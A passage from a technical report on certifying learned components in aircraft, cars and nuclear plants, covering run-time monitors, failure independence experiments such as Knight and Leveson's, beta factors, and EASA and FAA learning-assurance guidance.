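The two papers seem to disagree about whether developers can change the learned component without testing the monitor again because they study different kinds of monitor. The simulated car's monitor had an effectiveness of 0.76, averaged over one driver's errors, and that average changes with the mix of errors. Wan and colleagues' guarantee limits the worst case, so it holds for any mix. A monitor that averts at least 99% of *every* kind of dangerous situation will avert at least 99% for any driver, but one that averts 99% only on average may be useless against a rare kind, and the next driver may make mostly errors of that kind.

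Popov and Strigini similarly distinguished complete checkers, whose specification covers every error, from partial checkers, whose specification misses some. A complete checker can fail only through mistakes in building it. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, the consequence for certification is that some safety requirements still apply to the complex component if the monitor can't intervene in all of that component's possible failures.

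The monitors described so far differ a good deal in this respect:

| Monitor | Basis of its safety argument | After a change of component |
|---|---|---|
| Drone boundary, with a threshold that allows for the motors' full acceleration | Physics of the drone | Stays valid while the motors, load and position sensor stay the same |
| X-62A limits on g-force and attitude | Strength and handling of the airframe | Stay valid, but never covered collisions with other aircraft |
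| Auto GCAS | Terrain map, plus a 98% estimate for crashes by human pilots | The escape calculation stays valid, but the 98% may not |
| Shuttle's lidar checker | 3,000 staged encounters | Needs new tests |

Auto GCAS belongs partly in both groups. Its escape calculation doesn't depend on who is flying, but a learned pilot might fly toward unmapped masts more often than human pilots do, and the system would then prevent a smaller share of the learned pilot's crashes.

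Designers can also build filters to work with any controller from the start. *ShieldNN* (2020) checks each command from a vehicle's controller against a safe set and replaces the unsafe ones. Its proof covers every controller but only one simplified model of how a vehicle moves, so engineers still have to show that the real vehicle behaves like the model. Wan and colleagues likewise assume that someone can work out which actions are safe, which is most of the difficulty for a car among pedestrians.

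F3269 therefore makes upgrades easy to justify with only some of the monitors it permits. Cofer described the goal in 2020 as letting manufacturers change the complex function, and even its sensors, without recertifying the aircraft. That is reasonable when the monitor enforces a boundary or an altitude limit, if it doesn't use the sensors that change. But the standard also permits monitors that catch only some kinds of misbehaviour, and it doesn't require designers to say which kind of monitor they have built. With these partial monitors, the architecture can substitute for verifying the learned component only in the version that engineers tested.

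Vardal et al. (2024) propose a process that accepts this limit, in which developers recreate the monitors each time they retrain the model. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers have to assess the component and the monitor together after every change, and this can remove the saving in test time that made monitors attractive. Suppose a driver gets into danger once in 10,000 hours and the monitor must avert 99% of these situations, so that the car has one accident in a million hours. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor averts 99%, engineers need about 300 of this driver's own dangerous situations without a miss, which take 3 million hours to collect. Testing the whole car for one accident in a million hours also takes 3 million hours. Engineers can stage dangerous situations faster than the driver causes them, but the driver's own may be harder for the monitor.

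Manufacturers can reduce retesting by using fixed physical limits for as many hazards as possible, so that only the remaining hazards need new tests after an upgrade. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) similarly proposes that if a car has a separate safety system that is sufficient to avoid accidents and can be verified by conventional methods, engineers can count that evidence as prior confidence and drive fewer test miles. A boundary alone may be almost enough for a cargo drone over empty land, but a car in a city would still need new tests for pedestrians.

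## How engineers and regulators judge independence

Safety engineers use "independent" in two senses. Two components are independent in design if they share no parts, code or developers. They are statistically independent if knowing that one has failed does not change the odds that the other fails too. Anyone who multiplies two failure rates assumes statistical independence, but most of the evidence engineers can collect before a system enters service is about its design. The simulated car's monitor was independent of the driver in design, but it caught a smaller share of the errors as the driver improved.

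Software engineers have argued since the 1980s over whether designing programs separately makes their failures statistically independent. The best-known evidence comes from programs that students wrote for a university course.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of a program from one specification, and the system takes the majority output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program, which read simulated radar echoes, checked 15 geometrical conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass a different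 set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not filter out shared faults. All 27 then ran on the same million inputs, and a separately tested 28th program supplied the correct answers.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs, but this happened on 1,255. The gap was proportionally larger for three or more programs, which would have failed together on less than one input but did so on 704. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

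The statistical test compares the gap with the variation that chance would produce:

z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation ≈ (1,255 − 126) / 11.2 ≈ 100

If the programs had failed independently, z would have exceeded 2.33 only one time in a hundred.

Voting still helped. The published counts imply that three programs chosen at random would have produced a wrong majority, or no majority, on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 failures for an average single program. That is a 19-fold improvement, but it would have been more than 600-fold if the programs had failed independently.

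About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. In one case, the program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student, without copying, checked only one of these angles. The mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program failed on all 37 of those as well.

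### The objections

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics blamed a casual process and classroom programmers, and argued that a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. Professional experience didn't prevent shared faults either, since a participant with more than ten years of it had faults that coincided with those of a student who had none. The critics also complained that 200 tests were too few. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had also tested their own work, and cited another experiment, with eight versions, in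 which extensive testing tended to miss the faults that caused joint failures. A person who overlooks a case when writing a program may well overlook it when writing the tests.

The critics also pointed to a UCLA study of six programs in six languages, which had found very few identical faults. The study did not report how often its programs failed together, and a count of identical faults does not measure that. Two different mistakes, in unrelated parts of two programs, can both produce wrong answers on the same input, and a voter compares only the answers. The study's 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

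A replication is stronger evidence than any of these replies. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes a NASA-led project in which four universities produced 20 programs by a method close to the one the critics recommended. One of the critics, John Kelly, was on the team. After testing the programs on 921,000 inputs, the team also rejected the hypothesis that they fail independently.

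The objection about scale still holds, because the programs ran to only a few hundred lines and Knight and Leveson themselves said that the result might not extend to other applications. The experiment refutes the claim that separate teams guarantee independent failures, but nobody can apply its tenfold excess to an aircraft. The question has become practical again, since The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions of a program now that language models write them cheaply.

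### Why some inputs defeat everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail together when their authors never meet. Imagine every program that qualified programmers might write for a specification, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. A hard input has a high θ. If a developer picks two programs at random, both fail on input x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

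P(both fail) = p² + variance of θ

where p is the average failure probability of one program. Independence predicts p² alone, and that is correct only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard and cause 10% of programs to fail, while the rest cause no failures. An average program then fails on one input in 1,000. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on one input in a million. The true rate is 0.01 × 0.1², or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher. When one program fails, the input must be hard, so the other program has a 10% chance of failing too.

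Keeping the teams apart cannot reduce this excess, because the teams did not cause it. Adding versions also helps more slowly than independence predicts. For a distribution of difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee considered realistic, it took 17 versions to bring the failure probability below 10⁻⁹, instead of the predicted five. These figures are illustrations, because Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ. If there are inputs that more than half of all programs get wrong, adding versions makes the vote on those inputs worse.

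A learned driver and its monitor have less in common than two student programs, and what is hard for one may be easy for the other. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to channels that developers build by different methods:

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the same situations tend to be hard for both channels and negative if different situations are hard for each. Suppose a camera misses 10% of obstacles in fog and a radar misses 10% of obstacles beside metal barriers. If each condition accounts for 1% of driving and neither sensor fails otherwise, each misses one obstacle in 1,000. If fog never coincides with barriers, the two never miss the same obstacle, which is better than if their failures were independent. But if the radar also failed in fog instead of beside barriers, one obstacle in 10,000 would be missed by both.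 An engineer who tested each sensor separately would measure the same miss rates in both cases.

### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to multiply two probabilities without knowing the covariance. Their example was the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly call it free of faults, so it was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler, and might have no design faults.

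They call a channel perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it operates. The argument starts from the fact that the reactor is unprotected only when both channels fail on the same demand. The simple channel can fail only if it is imperfect. Assume the worst, that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. Then

P(both fail) ≤ P(complex channel fails and simple channel is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

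where p_A is the chance that the complex channel fails on a demand and p_B is the chance that the simple channel is imperfect.

The multiplication is valid because the simple channel's imperfection does not depend on the demand. The channel either contained a fault before the demand arrived or did not. When the complex channel fails, the demand is probably a hard one, which makes another channel more likely to fail. But for given values of p_A and p_B, the complex channel's failure is no evidence about whether the simple channel contains a fault.

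With p_A at one in 1,000 and p_B at one in 100, the bound is 10⁻⁵. If engineers build a hundred simple channels by the same process and one has a fault, ninety-nine of the resulting systems never fail. The other fails on up to one demand in 1,000, so the average failure rate is at most 10⁻⁵. But a manufacturer who installs the same monitor in every vehicle is relying on just one of those hundred channels. There is a 99% chance that no vehicle's monitor ever fails and a 1% chance that every vehicle's monitor has the same flaw.

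Littlewood and Rushby suggest supporting the one-in-100 figure with a formal specification of the safety property, a proof that the software meets it, and testing without a single failure, since one failure would disprove perfection. The record of earlier software built in the same way could also help. They consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but admit that nobody has experience in assessing them. At least 21 of the 27 student programs were imperfect despite passing 200 acceptance tests, so verification would have to reduce the chance of imperfection from at least 78% to 1%.

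Assessors also have to guess p_A as well as p_B, and one doubt can affect both guesses. If the complex channel fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the simple channel's developers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby collect such doubts in a separate term, C, and assume that the system always fails if they are justified:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

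They set C at 10⁻⁵, following a British nuclear rule that limits claims about common-cause failures to that figure. The total in the example is then about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels until p_A and p_B are each 10⁻⁴ would reduce their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would stay just above 10⁻⁵, and further work on either channel would gain almost nothing. In a follow-up on the same kind of system, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) still treat the dependence between an assessor's beliefs as an unresolved problem.

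The argument carries over to a monitor that watches a component in continuous use. The rate of undetected failures is at most

M + F_A × p_B

where F_A is the component's failure rate and M covers the sensors and other mechanisms that the two share. Suppose a learned autopilot heads out of its permitted area once in 1,000 hours. If its geofence monitor and recovery function together have a 1% chance of being imperfect, and the shared position receiver misleads both once in a million hours, the bound is 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁵, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Retraining the autopilot changes F_A but not p_B, so the monitor's evidence remains valid.

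The bound doesn't help with a monitor that is known to miss sometimes. An emergency brake that overlooks 1% of pedestrians is certainly imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the bound is just the failure rate of the learned driver alone. Such a monitor may still prevent most collisions, but its designer still needs the covariance. The possibly-perfect argument therefore suits much the same hazards as ASTM F3269, those that a simple, assured instrument can measure.

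### Independence in aircraft development

Regulators have to approve systems without knowing the covariance. Testing cannot measure it at the failure rates that matter, and Butler and Finelli considered subjective arguments for independence too weak to justify treating independence as an axiom. In practice, regulators rely on arguments about design and process.

Aircraft developers follow ARP4754, guidance from the engineering society SAE. Its 2010 edition, *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems*, names two attributes of independence. Functional independence means that two functions do different things, so a mistake in the requirements for one need not appear in the other. For example, wheel brakes and reverse thrust both slow an aircraft on the runway, but they work differently and have different requirements. Item development independence means that developers built the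 software or hardware items differently, for example with separate teams, programming languages and processors.

Engineers begin by listing each group of members whose misbehaviour could together cause a given accident. The FAA Software & AEH Conference's *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (2008) calls this a functional failure set. If the set has one member, that member needs the full assurance level. If it has several independent members, the developer may choose between two distributions:

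| Worst outcome | One member alone | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One at A, the others at C or higher | Two at B, any others at C or higher |
| Hazardous | B | One at B, the others at D or higher | Two at C, any others at D or higher |

No member may go below the level that its own failure would require. If both the functions and the items are independent, the developer may lower the rigour for the functions' requirements and for the items. If two teams build different items to one shared requirement, the developer may lower the rigour only for the items, because an error in the requirement would affect both. If two different functions run on the same operating system, that operating system stays at level A.

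One permitted design pairs a level C channel with a level A monitor, which resembles Simplex. But the table does not allow the channel's level to be lower than C, and level C software still needs requirements that trace down to the code, which developers cannot supply for a network's weights. ARP4754 therefore gives credit for the architecture but still requires the guarded component to be verified, so a learned function with no assurance evidence does not qualify. F3269 is much more permissive because it places no requirements on the complex function. The current edition of ARP4754, ARP4754B, keeps the general principles but moves the detailed assignment of levels to a companion document, ARP4761A, according to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*.

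None of these assignments uses a measured correlation. Engineers look for shared causes, using common-cause analysis in aviation and dependent failure analysis in cars, but regulators have disagreed about what counts as enough. The aviation authorities of Brazil, the European Union, the United States and Canada spent from 2022 to 2025 trying to agree. The result is their Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*. Under the authorities' rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and the authorities accept that one development error repeated in several similar units could count as a single failure.

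The report describes the industry's techniques for finding shared errors as "qualitative in nature", which has made a consistent standard hard to set. The underlying dispute is whether a rigorous process makes these errors rare enough, or whether the design must also survive one. The report sets out a method for judging how well a design tolerates errors. If some exposure remains, the developer can justify it by citing a service record, simplicity, extra testing or the crew's ability to intervene. A newly trained network has no service record and is not simple, so for a learned function most of the justification would have to come from the monitor.

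### The beta factor

Industrial plants put a number on shared failures. Under IEC 61508, the parent standard of ISO 26262, engineers can use a beta factor, β, which is the fraction of one channel's dangerous failures that disable the other channel as well. For two channels that each fail with probability p,

P(both fail) ≈ (1 − β)² p² + βp

If each channel fails on one demand in 1,000 and β is 5%, independent failures contribute about 9 × 10⁻⁷ to the probability that both channels fail, and shared failures contribute 5 × 10⁻⁵. Shared failures account for 98% of the total, so simply multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities would badly underestimate it. However reliable the channels are, adding a second one can't reduce the failure rate by more than a factor of 1/β, which is 20 here.

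Engineers usually get the value of β from a checklist. They award points for separating cables, using different technologies, training maintenance staff and so on, then look up the β that corresponds to the total. In the standard's tables, the basic values run from 0.5% to 5% for logic units and from 1% to 10% for sensors and actuators. The chosen value therefore rests on engineers' judgement of the design. Nuclear risk analysts have somewhat better evidence for pumps, valves and diesel generators, because they can pool records of joint failures from many plants.

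No such records exist for a new piece of software, and IEC 61508 intends its checklist for hardware. Knight and Leveson's counts suggest what might go wrong if someone applied it to programs anyway. On average across all pairs, a program shared just under 2% of its failures with the other, well within the standard's range. But individual pairs differed greatly. Program 8 failed on 323 inputs, and program 20 failed on all of them too. Program 16 failed on 62 inputs and program 3 on 2,297, but they never failed on the same one. Both pairs could have earned the same score on a process checklist, since the programs in each pair came from universities on opposite sides of the United States.

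A regulator approves one particular pair, so a β that is right on average may be badly wrong for the system in question.

### Diversity in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators focus more on what happens if redundant software channels fail together than on estimating how often they will. Since 1993 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has asked designers of digital protection systems to assume that a common fault disables a safety function in every redundant channel, and to show that the plant can still cope with each accident in its safety analysis. If it can't, the designers must provide a different means of protection and document why the same fault is unlikely to affect it. In 2023 the Commission also decided to allow arguments based on risk analysis.

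This approach has an advantage over ARP4754 and the beta factor because the designer gets no credit for believing that a shared fault is unlikely. Independence becomes an issue only for the backup, for which guidance from 1994 lists six kinds of diversity: design, equipment, function, people, signals and software. With signal diversity, the channels detect trouble through different physical quantities, such as temperature and pressure. This is probably the most valuable kind for a learned component because it changes which situations are hard, whereas a different programming language may not.

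British nuclear practice does not accept claims below 10⁻⁵ for common-cause failure. Assessors also judge a computer-based safety system on two "legs": production excellence, meaning how well developers built the system, and independent confidence-building measures, which are checks by people outside the development process. Diversity supplements this evidence. At Sizewell B, the primary software still had to be shown to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, even though it had a hard-wired backup. Nuclear practice therefore poorly fits the common description of architectural credit as a replacement for verification.

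*The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, found that the regulator's safety principles could stand but that its guidance would need interpretation for machine learning. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) reports that US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff, in a 2024 assessment, expected physics-based models in safety-significant roles. It also describes software faults shared by identical copies as the dominant common-cause concern in digital control, and design diversity as the established defence.

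Diversity has a good record where engineers have used it. Littlewood and Rushby note that Airbus aircraft with diverse flight-control software have flown an enormous number of hours with apparently no critical failure in the diverse parts. This record is encouraging, but it cannot show how much of the safety came from diversity and how much from building each channel well.

### Errors that both channels inherit

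Two incidents that Littlewood and Rushby analyse show how separate equipment can fail through a mistaken requirement. In one, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 lost power in two engines because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the system let the "healthiest" one send commands, but the one it chose could not transmit them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer was designed to ignore its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The monitor had its own hardware and a simple task, but it did not help because its alarm depended on the same faulty definition of a healthy fuel computer.

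In May 1997 a monitor that worked exactly as specified caused the pilots' main displays to go blank on an American Airlines Airbus A300 while they were trying to recover from a stall and violent rolling. The monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, so it reset the equipment that carried the data, but the roll rate was real. Proving that the software met its specification would not have revealed this problem, and neither would a second monitor that another team had built to the same specification.

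Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking the monitor's rules from the safety case for the whole system rather than from the requirements of the component it watches. On the A340, a rule about how fuel should be distributed among the tanks could have raised an alarm early in the flight. The monitor and the component then work from different requirements, which would count as functional independence under ARP4754. However, they still depend on any sensors they share. In 2008 an A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because an algorithm mishandled spikes in angle-of-attack readings. The aircraft's software was diverse elsewhere, but that algorithm had no diverse backup.

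Shared training data combines the problems of a shared sensor and a shared requirement. Two companies can use different networks, languages and processors, and so look independent on paper, while training on the same labelled images. If the labelling instructions omit trailers behind bicycles, both networks may learn to ignore them. The traditional attributes of independence concern how people write requirements and build items, so a reviewer has to think of the data as well. (Overlapping training data is also one reason to expect language models to make the same mistakes, which matters when one guards another.)

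Learned components, unlike conventional avionics software, fail often enough for engineers to measure how strongly the monitor's failures depend on theirs. Suppose a perception network misses one pedestrian in 1,000. A million recorded encounters contain about 1,000 misses, which engineers can replay to the monitor. If it catches every one, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 0.3% of the pedestrians the network misses. If it misses 50 of them but only one in 1,000 pedestrians overall, the two systems' failures are strongly dependent, regardless of the checklist result. This tests the pair that will operate, but the measurement applies only to that version of the network and needs repeating after retraining.

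The accuracy of such a count depends on the answers used to score it. Knight and Leveson took theirs from a 28th program, and they acknowledged that they would have missed a fault common to all 28. In a driving data set, the answers are human labels. If the labellers overlooked a pedestrian whom the network and the monitor also missed, the replay would record no failure.

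## What the FAA and EASA ask of the learned component itself

The less engineers know about a learned component, the more a system's safety depends on its monitor. Regulators can reduce that dependence by asking for direct evidence about the component, such as what data it was trained on and how well it handles inputs it was not trained on. EASA has a detailed scheme for this, called learning assurance, and is turning it into rules. The FAA has published guiding principles and sponsored research into how to argue that a neural network is safe.

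### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA set out the scheme in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024). Engineers can't trace a network's weights to requirements, so under the scheme they focus instead on the data and the learning process. They aim to be confident that they have found and corrected the errors in that process and that the component meets its requirements. The paper is guidance, not law, but EASA said in 2023 that it was already applying earlier versions to certification projects through special conditions.

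The steps can be illustrated with a small neural network that uses a camera image to estimate how far an aircraft is from the runway's centreline and at what angle it is pointing. The FAA-sponsored report *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's data and test results but does not assess it under EASA's scheme.

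The developer first defines the operational domain, the conditions in which the whole system has to work. These include weather, location and speed, and how they affect one another. For example, a wet runway may lower the crosswind an aircraft can handle. The developer then defines a more detailed operational design domain for the learned component, which for the runway network might include image brightness and camera height. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), EASA treats these domains as a proxy for traceability. Because engineers can't link an output to a requirement, they can instead show that it arose in conditions the component is meant to handle.

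The data must be correct, complete and representative of that domain. The runway network had about 179,000 training images and 26,000 test images. All of them came from a flight simulator and showed one runway from the right wing of one type of aircraft, so they provide no evidence about other runways. Completeness is hard even in a narrow domain. If ten conditions matter and engineers divide each into five ranges, there are nearly ten million combinations, and 179,000 images can cover less than 2% of them.

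After training, the developer tests whether the network generalises to new data and whether it is robust to disturbances. Paul and colleagues report the errors of several versions of the runway network, including these three (lower is better):

| Training images | Morning test | Afternoon test | Overcast test | Night test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning only | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Night only | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
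| All four conditions | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The network trained on everything had the lowest error of the networks at night, but that error was still four to six times its error in the other conditions. A developer could exclude night from the operational design domain, and would then need an assured way to stop the system from operating at night. The scores combine errors in distance and angle, so they don't show whether the aircraft would stay on the runway.

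EASA also asks for bounds on how much worse the network might perform in operation than in tests, and tight bounds are hard to obtain. Suppose a network made no serious errors on 26,396 independent images, the size of this test set. Engineers could be 95% confident only that its serious error rate is below one in 8,800 images. At ten images a second, it could still make a serious error about every 15 minutes.

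Converting the trained model to run on the aircraft's computer can change its outputs, so engineers verify it again there. EASA draws the development process as a W instead of the usual V because it adds a cycle for data and learning to the one for implementation.

Once the system is in service, the company must keep collecting operational data, look for events and trends that might reduce safety margins, and correct any problems it finds. The network stays frozen because the 2024 guidance doesn't cover models that go on learning after approval. Retraining therefore changes the approved design, and EASA says it may need new criteria for classifying such changes. These requirements are more demanding than those ASTM F3269 seems to impose.

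EASA's objectives let developers choose much of the method. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that no regulatory guidelines cover the tools and methods for meeting the objectives on the operational design domain. Two developers could mean quite different things when they claim that their data are representative.

### What a monitor can make up for

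EASA expects some of this evidence to be missing, because engineers can't always understand the inner workings of a neural network well enough. Once developers have planned the rest of the work, they must decide whether the remaining risk calls for "safety risk mitigation". One form EASA suggests is close to Simplex, with a monitor on the learned component's output and a conventional backup. The safety assessment then covers the monitor and backup too, and may require them to be independent of the learned component.

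A monitor can compensate for gaps in learning assurance and in explainability (the ability to tell people how the system reached a result), but not for a weak safety assessment or poor information security. EASA says the mitigation should match the remaining risk, but doesn't say how large a gap a monitor may fill. Because it describes mitigation as a response to partial coverage of the objectives, a developer who skipped learning assurance altogether could hardly claim to have followed the guidance, however good the monitor was.

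EASA also restricts which functions can contain learned components. For supervised learning, in which a network trains on labelled examples, the strictest level it will accept at first is level C. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, the limit is level D. EASA set these limits because there are no agreed ways to meet the hardest objectives at stricter levels.

For now, developers may not lower the assurance level of any item within the learned part of a system either. They therefore can't use the ARP4754 option of lowering a channel to level C when an independent level A monitor checks it. On a plain reading of EASA's guidance, a learned channel would have to stay at level A, and EASA doesn't yet accept learned channels at that level. The monitor would make the aircraft safer, but the developer would get no architectural credit for it. EASA says it will revisit both restrictions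 as it gains experience.

### The rules under way

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They respond to the European Union's AI Act, and EASA intends them as a general framework that it can later extend to other areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers two levels of data-driven systems. Level 1 systems assist people, and Level 2 systems can select and carry out actions under human oversight.

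Public comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had yet to respond to them. EASA had also yet to release a second proposal, planned for 2026, which will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

The guidance has meanwhile moved ahead of the rules. EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper on 3 June, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, as the driver in Terrosi and colleagues' simulation did. It also adds Level 3 (advanced automation), in which the human may be remote or absent.

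Level 3 makes run-time monitoring more important because nobody may be watching. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, which summarises the foreword and introduction of the proposed issue, describes remote oversight, in which a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert, and delegated oversight, in which an independent "operational oversight system" replaces the person watching. Both depend on automatic detection, since a remote supervisor can't correct an error that triggers no alert. Delegated oversight comes close to a monitor, provided that the oversight system is itself assured. If that system needed a learned component to recognise danger, the component would need its own evidence.

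The proposed issue also adds a new kind of credit, under which the required assurance level of a learned function could be lowered by one if the function demonstrably made operations safer overall and a dedicated EASA board agreed. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures or go below a set floor. Unlike architectural credit, which is given for the presence of a guard, this credit is given for the learned function's own safety benefit, so a learned warning system that prevented many crashes might qualify without any monitor.

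A joint group from SAE and EUROCAE, a European body that writes avionics standards, is developing an industry standard that could supply some of the missing methods, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. In March 2024 the standard was unfinished, and EASA planned to use the group's progress to complete its own list of acceptable methods.

### The FAA's principles

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed once its designer releases it, from "learning" AI, which adapts while it operates. The FAA wants separate assurance methods for each, and its discussion of aircraft certification concerns learned AI. Testing before release can provide evidence about a learned system because the tested version is the one that flies. Vukas's autopilot in the F3269 appendix keeps learning in flight, so it depends much more on its guards.

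The roadmap applies existing aviation rules to AI except where they prove inadequate, and starts with low-risk uses. It holds designers responsible for showing that their systems perform acceptably. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, since that can blur who is responsible. The FAA said that industry had no method at the time for assuring the safety of AI.

The FAA also mentions a safety system that machine learning helped to build. ACAS X, the latest set of standards for airborne collision avoidance, replaces hand-designed scenarios with weighted risk models that engineers developed through machine learning. A learned component could hardly serve as a monitor under F3269, but ACAS X shows that machine learning can still help to build a safety system if engineers can assure the result.

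*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) addresses run-time assurance more directly. It is the final report of a project that ran from September 2021 to September 2024 and reviewed methods for verifying learned components. The project treated run-time assurance as one way to reduce risk, alongside contingency management (planning what a system does when something goes wrong). Its recommendations include new standards and certification processes for AI and more research on real-time monitoring. Both this report and the runway study are research, not FAA policy.

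### A level A argument for the runway network

The runway study goes beyond EASA's present limits by assuming level A. In its hypothetical system, three cameras feed three neural networks after touchdown, and a flight management system uses the networks' estimates to steer the aircraft along the centreline, with or without a pilot who can override it. Paul and colleagues had earlier worked through a level D example and wanted a more demanding test of their method.

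The method uses the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as the basis for an alternative way to show compliance when existing standards don't fit. A product that has all three properties counts as safe:

| Property | General meaning | What engineers must show for a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The specified behaviour is correct and complete, given what is wanted | The requirements are complete and verifiable, and the development data suit the expected operating conditions |
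| Correctness | The product does what the specification requires in those conditions | The network passes tests on separate data, both after training and on its target computer |
| Innocuity | Anything the specification doesn't require causes no unacceptable harm | A requirement on the component or on a later part of the system mitigates each identified failure |

For conventional software, traceability can support innocuity. A network has no separate parts to trace, so Paul and colleagues instead list the ways it could contribute to an accident and write a requirement to deal with each. If the list is complete and the requirements work, no hidden behaviour can cause unacceptable harm. They acknowledge that it is hard to prove such a list complete for a real-world system. It might omit a fault like the bear detector's reliance on snow.

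One failure on their list occurs when noise or distortion absent from the training data makes the network give wrong values. To address this, they require the training set to include altered images that cover all known, non-hostile variations that could affect the output. This is a reasonable substitute for a requirement on code, but it can't address unknown variations.

The listed requirements also specify that the network "shall compute the angle" to the centreline, but not how accurately. They are illustrations, and a real project would need a tolerance before anyone could test whether the angle was correct.

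Paul and colleagues separate development data from qualification data. The engineers who train the network must not see the data used to judge it, and the people who judge it must not use the training data. This prevents the developers from tuning the network to the test, but it doesn't help if both data sets come from a simulator that never shows rubber marks over the centreline.

### How much rests on the surrounding components

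Even a well-trained network will sometimes give a wrong answer to an ordinary image that it hasn't seen before. Paul and colleagues call this acceptable behaviour for an AI model, but they count it as a failure because it could lead to a catastrophe. The network can't detect the error because it has nothing to compare its answer with. Paul and colleagues therefore use three networks and require the flight management system to announce that it can't determine the aircraft's position if all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

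The requirement doesn't define how long a cycle lasts, which could matter a great deal. An aircraft rolling at 30 m/s and pointing 3 degrees off the centreline drifts sideways at about 1.6 m/s. At ten cycles a second, it drifts 1.6 metres before the announcement. At one cycle a second, the rate at which the simulator recorded the images, it drifts 16 metres and leaves a runway 30 metres wide.

Disagreement is also a weak test if the networks make the same mistakes. Three networks with the same training data may all follow a tar seam that looks like the centreline, and the system would give no warning. The separate cameras help when one lens is dirty, but not at night, when even the best network did much worse. The programs written by Knight and Leveson's students shared faults even though the students shared no data, so there is little reason to expect three copies of one network to fail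 independently. Paul and colleagues say they chose redundancy as a simple example and that other solutions exist.

An input filter sits in front of each network and blocks images unlike its training data, so the network gives no answer where it might have given a wrong one. But the hazard assessment rates the loss of steering data from all three networks as catastrophic, just like seriously misleading data. If unusual glare makes all three filters block their images, the aircraft still has to steer. The study mentions that the flight management system can draw on other sensors, but it doesn't specify the conventional recovery function that F3269 would require to keep the aircraft on the runway. Announcing the loss may be enough when a pilot is on board to respond, but otherwise something else has to act on the announcement.

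The argument covers only the filter and the network. Engineers separately verify the image processing that comes before them and the flight management system that comes after, using either existing standards such as DO-178C or the Overarching Properties. The argument can show innocuity as long as suitable requirements on the flight management system exist, and proof that the system meets them comes from elsewhere. This division is sensible, but it means that a complete argument about the network can't establish that the aircraft is safe.

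Much of the evidence is also still missing. The study states what engineers would have to prove and leaves them to choose how. Paul and colleagues list several unsolved problems:

- defining an abnormal input precisely enough to build the filter
- testing whether data represent a complex environment
- estimating a network's failure probability as engineers do for a sensor
- detecting the network's failures reliably while it runs

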